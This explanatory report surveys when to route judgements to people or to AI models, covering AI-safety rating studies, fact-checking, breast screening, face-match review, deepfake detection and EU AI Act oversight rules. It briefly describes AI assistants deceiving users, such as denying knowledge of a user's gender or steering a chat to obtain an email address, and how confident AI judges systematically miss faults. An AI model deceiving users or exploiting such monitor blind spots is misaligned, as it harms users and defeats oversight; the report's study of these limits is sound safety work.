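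The main obstacle was that confidence only weakly indicated who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, and Gemini's did so with an AUC of 0.68. Agreement among the three people predicted whether their answer was right with an AUC of 0.64. Adjusting the scores so that "80% confident" meant right 80% of the time did not necessarily help, because routing depends on confidence being different for right and wrong answers.

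Some routers sent all or nearly all questions to the same source. One that used statistical predictions of who would be right always chose Gemini over people, so it missed all 418 questions on which people could have corrected Gemini. The researchers also trained routers on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. One of these sent 96% of the questions to people. None of these consistently did better than relying on the better source alone.

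### Showing people the model's answers

One method of assistance in the study lowered human accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong from 36.7% to 20.6%, although assistance could in principle make people more useful by helping them find errors. The method showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%.

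The opportunity therefore fell from 12.7% of all questions to about 7.1%, and the perfect router's score fell from 78.0% to 72.4%. People had become more like the model, which made them less useful for correcting it. Similarly, when Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, human accuracy rose to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong.

In one conversation, an AI assistant's answer assumed the user was male, and the assistant then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive. Of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions, two answered that it was not deceptive, although the correct answer was among the options.

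Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not confirm that they had assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. But the same pattern appeared with both methods, and it is what one would expect if people defer to plausible suggestions.

### A case where confidence worked

Routing by confidence did help in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people and a model checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses for factual accuracy. The model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

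The model was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data, which slightly inflates the result, but other thresholds also improved accuracy.

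This was possible because the model's accuracy fell with its confidence, and people's accuracy fell less on the same sentences. Neither pattern held reliably in Shi and colleagues' datasets. For example, when Sonnet's answers were divided, people were right in most of their disagreements with it about cultural knowledge, but Sonnet was right in most of those about reasoning problems.

Jain and colleagues also compared nine kinds of assistance on the low-confidence sentences. Showing people only search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy improved on sentences the model had judged correctly and didn't fall on those it had misjudged. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate on the misjudged sentences.

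The combined system reached 91.3% when it used the majority vote of people who saw only the evidence. Part of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because the researchers collected these ratings later and some raters had taken part before. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first. Seeing the evidence no longer clearly helped individuals, and seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

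### Which kinds of task favour people

If confidence is a poor guide, a router could use the type of task instead. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for task types that could guide routing among 1,886 questions on knowledge, reading, reasoning and deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions and people on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, which implies that the model was right and people wrong on about 28%. Confidence routing raised accuracy by 0.4 points, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

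The researchers then read the questions on which people and the model disagreed:

- People did better on facts they could find with a single search, and the model on questions that required linking several facts.
- People recognised social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation to obtain a researcher's email address. The model was better at noticing suspicious links and code.
- People recognised everyday fraud, while the model noticed small departures from instructions in routine work, such as a wrong payment amount.

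These patterns are plausible but come from few examples. People were right and the model wrong on only 12 of the fact-finding questions, for instance. To test whether the patterns would carry over, Shi and colleagues turned them into written rules, which GPT-5.4-mini used to decide who should answer each question. This routing scored an average of 1.1 points below the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules improved scores on detecting deception but lowered them on cultural knowledge. Adding worked examples to the instructions changed the routing on 20 of 54 logic puzzles.

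Shi and colleagues found that, on one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. On safe tasks, though, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. People were evidently more willing to refuse, so at least part of their advantage on unsafe tasks came from a lower threshold for refusing. A developer might get some of the same corrections by telling Sonnet to be more cautious.

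On questions about cultural knowledge, people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements where Sonnet had marked more than one answer as true. Sending all such questions to people would have raised accuracy by about six points, far more than any tested router did. But 93% of the questions had exactly one true answer, so asking Sonnet to choose a single answer might have worked as well and cost less. Before paying for human review, a developer should check whether a pattern in the errors points to a simpler fix.

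### Preference labels

Developers also have to decide who should supply the preference labels that train reward models. In a small test from the study by Shi and colleagues, people and models saw pairs of replies from an AI assistant and predicted which one the original user had preferred. On 412 pairs, people were right 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when people and Sonnet agreed, they were right only about half the time.

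When people and Sonnet disagreed, people were right on 42 of the 67 pairs with nearly identical replies, and Sonnet was right on 75 of the 103 other pairs. Sending only the nearly identical pairs to people would have raised accuracy from 53% to about 57%, whereas none of the tested routers beat Sonnet alone. The rule still needs testing on new pairs, because it comes from the same data and people's lead on similar replies is barely larger than chance could produce.

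The raters had to guess a stranger's preference without seeing the earlier conversation. Asking the actual user would give a much better label. So for preferences, whom to ask can matter more than whether to ask a person or a model.

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* presents a router that chooses among several reward models. The router first estimates each model's reliability from existing preference data, then updates those estimates during training. It uses Thompson sampling, which picks each model about as often as that model is likely to be the best, given the data so far. The router therefore occasionally uses a model that looks worse, which can show whether its estimate was wrong. This router chooses only among models, but a developer could add people as a more expensive option.

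### When a judge is confident and wrong

Confidence routing fails completely when a fault has no effect on the model's judgement. Suppose a developer has 10,000 Japanese speech clips, 5% of which have misplaced accents and no other faults. A judge as insensitive to accents as the six quality predictors described earlier passes every clip with 95% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 95% of the clips are sound. But its confidence is the same for faulty and sound clips, so any threshold sends people either all the clips or none.

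Xu and colleagues found something similar. On general questions, the best measure of the model's confidence predicted whether its answer was right with an AUC of 0.81. On three sets of conversations and agent records that might contain deception, every measure scored close to 0.50, which is about the same as guessing. Adjusting the scores can't fix this, because they contain almost no information about which answers are wrong.

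Asking the model repeatedly may not reveal the problem either. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet gave the same answer five times out of five on 39 unsafe household tasks that it got wrong and people got right. The router treated this agreement as maximum confidence and sent none of the 39 to a person.

The error can also perpetuate itself. If people review only the items the model is unsure about, they never see the faults it confidently misses. The developer's records then contain no examples of these faults, so a router trained on the records can't learn to send them to people.

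### Routing by measured perceptual strengths

The studies by Shi, Jain and Xu and their colleagues consist almost entirely of text, so applying them to sound, images and video is an inference. Routing could be easier for some perceptual tasks because people outperform models on them by so much. The opportunity minus the risk always equals people's accuracy minus the model's. In the text study this was −2.8 points, so a router could gain only by picking out individual questions. If people are right on 95% of the items in some category and the model on 55%, the opportunity is at least 40% and the risk at most 5%. Sending the whole category to people would then capture most of the possible gain without predicting who will be right about each item.

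To find such categories, a developer would need to audit by type of fault, planting known faults among sound items and measuring how often people and the judge flag each type. About 100 examples of a fault are enough to estimate its detection rate to within ten percentage points. Reviewers should see the planted items during ordinary work, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. The reviewers should also be the people who would do the job, such as native listeners for accents.

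The router must assign an item before its faults have been identified, so it can use only what is visible in advance, such as the language of a clip or whether a video shows a hand touching an object. It may therefore be better to route each question about an item separately, to the person or software that answers it better. For a Japanese clip, a quality predictor could check for noise while a native listener checks the accents. For a robot video, a specialised detector could check whether the robot's arm changes length while a person checks whether the gripper really moves the cup. People then don't spend time on faults that software already detects well.

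An audit covers only the faults that someone thought to plant. To find others, people also need to check a random sample of the items that the judge passed, including those on which it was most confident. If a share p of these items has some unknown fault and reviewers notice a share d of such faults, the chance that n random checks reveal at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

With p = 2% and d = 90%, 300 checks will almost certainly find an example. With p = 0.1%, the chance is only 24%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,300 checks. Random checks are therefore good for discovering common blind spots but not rare ones.

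Random checks also let the developer estimate how many faults the system is missing. If reviewers check 2% of the passed items and find six faults, the estimate is that about 300 got through, although with so few examples the true figure could be between about 110 and 650. These figures will be too low if the reviewers missed some faults themselves. The calculation is valid only if the sample is random, so the developer must keep these checks separate from items that people reviewed for other reasons.

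Reviewers should make these checks without seeing the judge's verdict. Otherwise they may repeat its mistakes, as the assisted raters did, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the judge has no blind spot.

The developer would also have to repeat the audit regularly, ideally whenever the judge, its instructions, the reviewers or the generator changes. A single new model can make a rule wasteful, as GPT-6 Astra would have done to a rule that sent line-tracing questions to people. Reviewers change too, as the fact-checkers did with practice. A new generator may produce faults that neither people nor the judge have seen before, especially if its developer trained it against the judge.

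## Results when people and machines review together

Routing brought almost no gain in the text-based studies of AI safety. It has worked better in breast screening, where researchers have tested it in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

### Breast screening

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to a procedure that used software in three steps:

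1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes.
3. The software marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The table adds the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

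| | Software and radiologists | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If two radiologists would otherwise have read every examination, about one in eight still had two readers and the rest had one. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the false-alarm rate was 1.5% both with and without AI support.

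The difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be chance, although Lund University presents it as fewer missed cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers did meet their goal, which was to show that the new procedure was at most 20% worse.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is also hard to interpret, because about two-thirds of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The percentage is the share of cancers found at screening out of those cancers and interval cancers combined. Per 1,000 women, screening found 1.4 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, for instance at the next screening, or never caused harm. The European panel considers finding most of them a real benefit because they were invasive but small and had not spread to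 the lymph nodes. Determining how many women benefited would require longer follow-up.

Having fewer readers doesn't explain why radiologists found more cancers, so the software's marks or scores probably helped them. The trial changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

The score is useful for routing because it concentrates the cancers in a small group. In a Norwegian study of past screenings, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. Cancer is therefore much more common among the mammograms that get a second reader, which may also mean that readers miss fewer cancers because of their rarity. But the software gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, the other 55% would have had only one reader. A newer version of the software did no better on interval cancers.

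Software could also decide some cases alone. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. Their method uses past cases with known outcomes to identify the software scores at which clinicians were more reliable than the software. It then defers to clinicians on cases with those scores and accepts the software's verdict on the rest. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than standard double reading without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. This was a simulation, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI, in which the tested procedure determined women's care.

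### Radiologists and wrong advice

Showing radiologists a wrong suggestion can make them much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists place mammograms in the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

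| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, so the study measures the effect of wrong suggestions, not how often a good system would make them.

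Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists can also give good advice too little weight. In their experiment, access to an AI system's predictions did not consistently improve diagnoses. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually have either a radiologist or the software read a case, rather than a radiologist assisted by the software.

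The two studies are consistent, because a person who can't tell good advice from bad can reject too much of the good and accept too much of the bad.

### Reviewing an algorithm's face matches

Police and passport agencies often use software to search a database and list similar faces. A person then picks the match, if there is one. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this with real Australian passport photographs and lists of eight candidates. Half the lists contained the right person, so someone who always answered "none of them" would have been right 50% of the time. Students gave the right answer for 45% of adult faces and 39% of children's faces.

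Passport officers who used the software at work did no better than students, while seven specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. In an official test, the algorithm placed the right person among its top eight candidates in about 90% of searches. An agency that quoted only that figure would greatly overstate the accuracy of the whole procedure.

Current algorithms make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder for people to catch. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had rated as very similar. They also included some genuine matches and did not reveal the algorithms' verdicts. They sorted the pairs by how strict a threshold each had passed. The middle percentage in the table is calculated from the paper's d′ and criterion.

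| How often the algorithm wrongly matches two people at this threshold | False matches that reviewers accepted | Reviewers' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Strict thresholds leave far fewer errors overall, although they make human review of each case less effective, as Edakoth and colleagues warn. Suppose an algorithm compares a million pairs of different people. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these acceptance rates would let through about 90. At 1 in 100,000, it produces 10, and they would let through two or three.

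The acceptance rate for the hardest group also varied by algorithm, from about 17% to 29%. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to that group, so one or two unusually similar pairs could explain much of the difference. An agency should test reviewers on the errors of the algorithm it plans to buy, but this experiment can't establish which kinds of algorithm suit human review.

The reviewers also accepted only 67% of the genuine matches, which were the least similar-looking pairs available. At that rate, checking an algorithm's matches raises overall accuracy only if roughly three in ten or more are false. That could happen when police search a large database for someone who may not be in it, but it is very unlikely at an airport gate, where nearly everyone carries their own passport.

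### When reviewers see the verdict

Reviewers at work usually see what the algorithm decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) labelled pairs of faces with the verdicts of a fictitious algorithm that was right half the time. People's ratings moved towards the label whether it was right or wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes another experiment, in which people followed such labels even when told to ignore them. It also reports that time pressure increases this reliance.

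Those fictitious algorithms were much less accurate than real ones. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, used the output of a real algorithm and added a few errors, mostly on the pairs that were hardest for it. In five experiments, people first matched faces alone and then with the algorithm's verdict. People became more accurate when the verdicts were right more than 90% of the time, but on average they never did as well as the algorithm alone. They overruled many correct verdicts and accepted many wrong ones. This happened even when the algorithm's only errors were on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help.

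A short calculation shows why it is so hard to improve on an accurate algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is right on a share m of pairs, and a reviewer keeps a share a of its right verdicts and corrects a share r of its wrong ones. The final accuracy is

A = ma + (1 − m)r

which is higher than m only if

(1 − m)r > m(1 − a)

One of the algorithms in these experiments was right 97.6% of the time. A reviewer who corrected all of its errors would still lower accuracy if they also overruled more than about 2.5% of its correct verdicts. With an algorithm that is right 90.5% of the time, the same reviewer could overrule up to 10.5% of the correct verdicts before accuracy fell.

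A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, while a missed match may only cause a delay, so an agency might accept lower overall accuracy to avoid false matches. It should then measure how many false matches its reviewers catch and how many genuine matches they reject.

Other information on the screen can matter more than the algorithm's score. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared pictures of criminals with three candidates each. All the candidates were presumably innocent. In one task, the candidates had made-up confidence scores. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the criminal, though that face also always appeared first. The scores did not affect whom people chose, but 74% wrongly chose somebody.

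In the other task, each candidate came with a randomly chosen fact. Of the people who named a candidate, 51% picked the one with convictions for similar crimes, compared with the 33% expected by chance. So information unrelated to the faces affected what was supposed to be a visual comparison.

### Deepfake video with a model's prediction

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) found that people and a model detected deepfakes more accurately together than either did alone. They ran two online experiments with 15,016 participants. Ordinary viewers and the leading detector of the time were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Pooling many viewers' answers cancelled some of their individual errors. Manipulations that disrupt face perception, such as turning a video upside down, made people less accurate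 but hardly affected the detector.

In one experiment, participants gave an answer, saw the detector's prediction and could then change their answer. With the prediction, they were more accurate than either people or the detector alone. But wrong predictions often made them less accurate than before.

Detectors trained on older face manipulations did poorly on the recent fakes in the DF26 collection, so their predictions would now mislead viewers much more often. A detector that recognises the newest fakes could still help, but a company would have to test how well its users judge current videos with the detector's help, since the 2022 result is weak evidence of that.

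### Which side was better alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. To test for complementarity, they compared people working with an AI system against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two, by 0.23 standard deviations, but much better than people alone, by 0.64. A company that compares assisted staff only with unassisted staff can therefore report a large improvement without noticing that the system would have done better alone.

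The result depended on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. Where people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI system did, the combination performed worse than it by 0.54 standard deviations. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%.

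In most of these experiments, a person saw the system's output and made the final decision. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when advice about it is wrong, and the calculation above shows that a weaker adviser leaves more room for improvement. Both points favour giving people the final say on perceptual judgements they make better than a model, such as whether a Japanese accent is right, and count against letting ordinary reviewers overrule a leading face-matching algorithm.

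The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. Models have since overtaken people on more tasks, so more combinations may now be in the group that does worse. Very few of the experiments divided the work in advance, so the average can't be used to judge arrangements like MASAI's, in which a score determines how many people review.

### The order of work

A person can judge first, see the machine's verdict first, or work without knowledge of it until somebody combines the two results.

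In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded an answer before they saw the system's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have been reluctant to abandon an answer they had committed to.

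In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) had 110 participants judge 160 pairs of faces, of which only 10% showed different people. After each answer, participants saw an algorithm's output and judged the pair again. The algorithm was right about every pair, and the researchers had told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Every participant still overruled it at least once, so nobody reached 100% accuracy.

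One group of participants saw only the algorithm's verdict of "match" or "mismatch", a second also saw a similarity score, and a third saw no output from the algorithm. The first two groups became equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but the group that saw only the verdict was more inclined to answer "match", about as inclined as the group that saw no output. Seeing the score also led people to change their confidence less when it was close to the algorithm's threshold. The score seems to have reduced a bias that comes from seeing mostly matches, so showing it with the verdict is better than showing the verdict alone.

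Reviewers who read independently can't influence each other's readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial by Dembrower and colleagues. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and if either of them or the software flagged it, radiologists discussed it. Because every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same 55,581 women. Two radiologists would have found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the software 261, and all three 269.

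One radiologist and the software did at least as well as two radiologists, while needing half the initial readings. Averaging independent judgements from a forensic examiner and an algorithm also worked well for faces. Judging independently keeps people's errors different from the machine's. Those differences tend to disappear when the machine influences people, as in the 2026 safety study, where assisted raters became more like the model.

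These studies used different images and people, so we can't strictly rank the three orders from their results. Independent readings are still the safest default when a developer has the resources for them. Letting the machine go first can also work, as it did in MASAI, but there the software was accurate, the readers were trained, and the software mainly directed their effort and attention instead of giving them a verdict to approve.

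### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in biometrics, employment and border control. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

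A further rule covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

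These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for biometrics and the other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision among the reasons.

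### Whether two people are a good safeguard

Two people let through fewer false matches than one, but they also reject more genuine ones. The table applies the rule to the reviewers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, using the hardest false matches. A single reviewer could also accept fewer false matches by demanding stronger evidence, so the table includes stricter single reviewers with the same d′ for comparison.

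| Who must accept the match | False matches accepted | Genuine matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 4% | 45% |
| One stricter reviewer | 4% | 32% |
| Two reviewers whose answers correlate at 0.5 | 13% | 56% |
| One moderately strict reviewer | 13% | 54% |

A second reviewer adds useful information if the two reviewers' errors are independent, but achieves little more than telling the first to be stricter if their answers correlate at 0.5. The correlation is unknown, but some is likely because certain pairs of strangers look alike to almost everyone. Both reviewers would also know that the algorithm had declared a match, which pushes their answers in the same direction.

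The Act requires "separate" verification but doesn't say that the second person must be unaware of the first person's answer. One of the two can be the person operating the system, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a qualified colleague check each match without knowing the first reviewer's judgement. They also suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent to the list of candidates. Picking one of these faces is an error, so the agency can count these errors and see which reviewers make them often.

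The requirement of competence and training is useful only if agencies test for ability. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their experience or training. Forensic laboratories, where several trained staff agree on an answer, did far better in the 2018 proficiency test than individual novices. Two people could therefore be a strong safeguard if each has passed a hard test, but attending a course may not be enough.

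The evidence for the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is weaker, because people followed an algorithm's labels even after being told to ignore them. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has recorded an answer, or showing the verdict with a similarity score, would change what the reviewer knows when judging. Regulators could write such details into the technical standards, which are still unfinished.

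None of these experiments had two people confirm the same algorithmic match under the conditions the law describes. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly by giving pairs of reviewers a realistic mixture of true and false matches, varying whether the second reviewer knows the first one's answer, and counting how often they accept false matches and reject true ones. Police would benefit most from the results because a false match can lead them to arrest the wrong person, but they are among the users that national law can exempt from the two-person rule.
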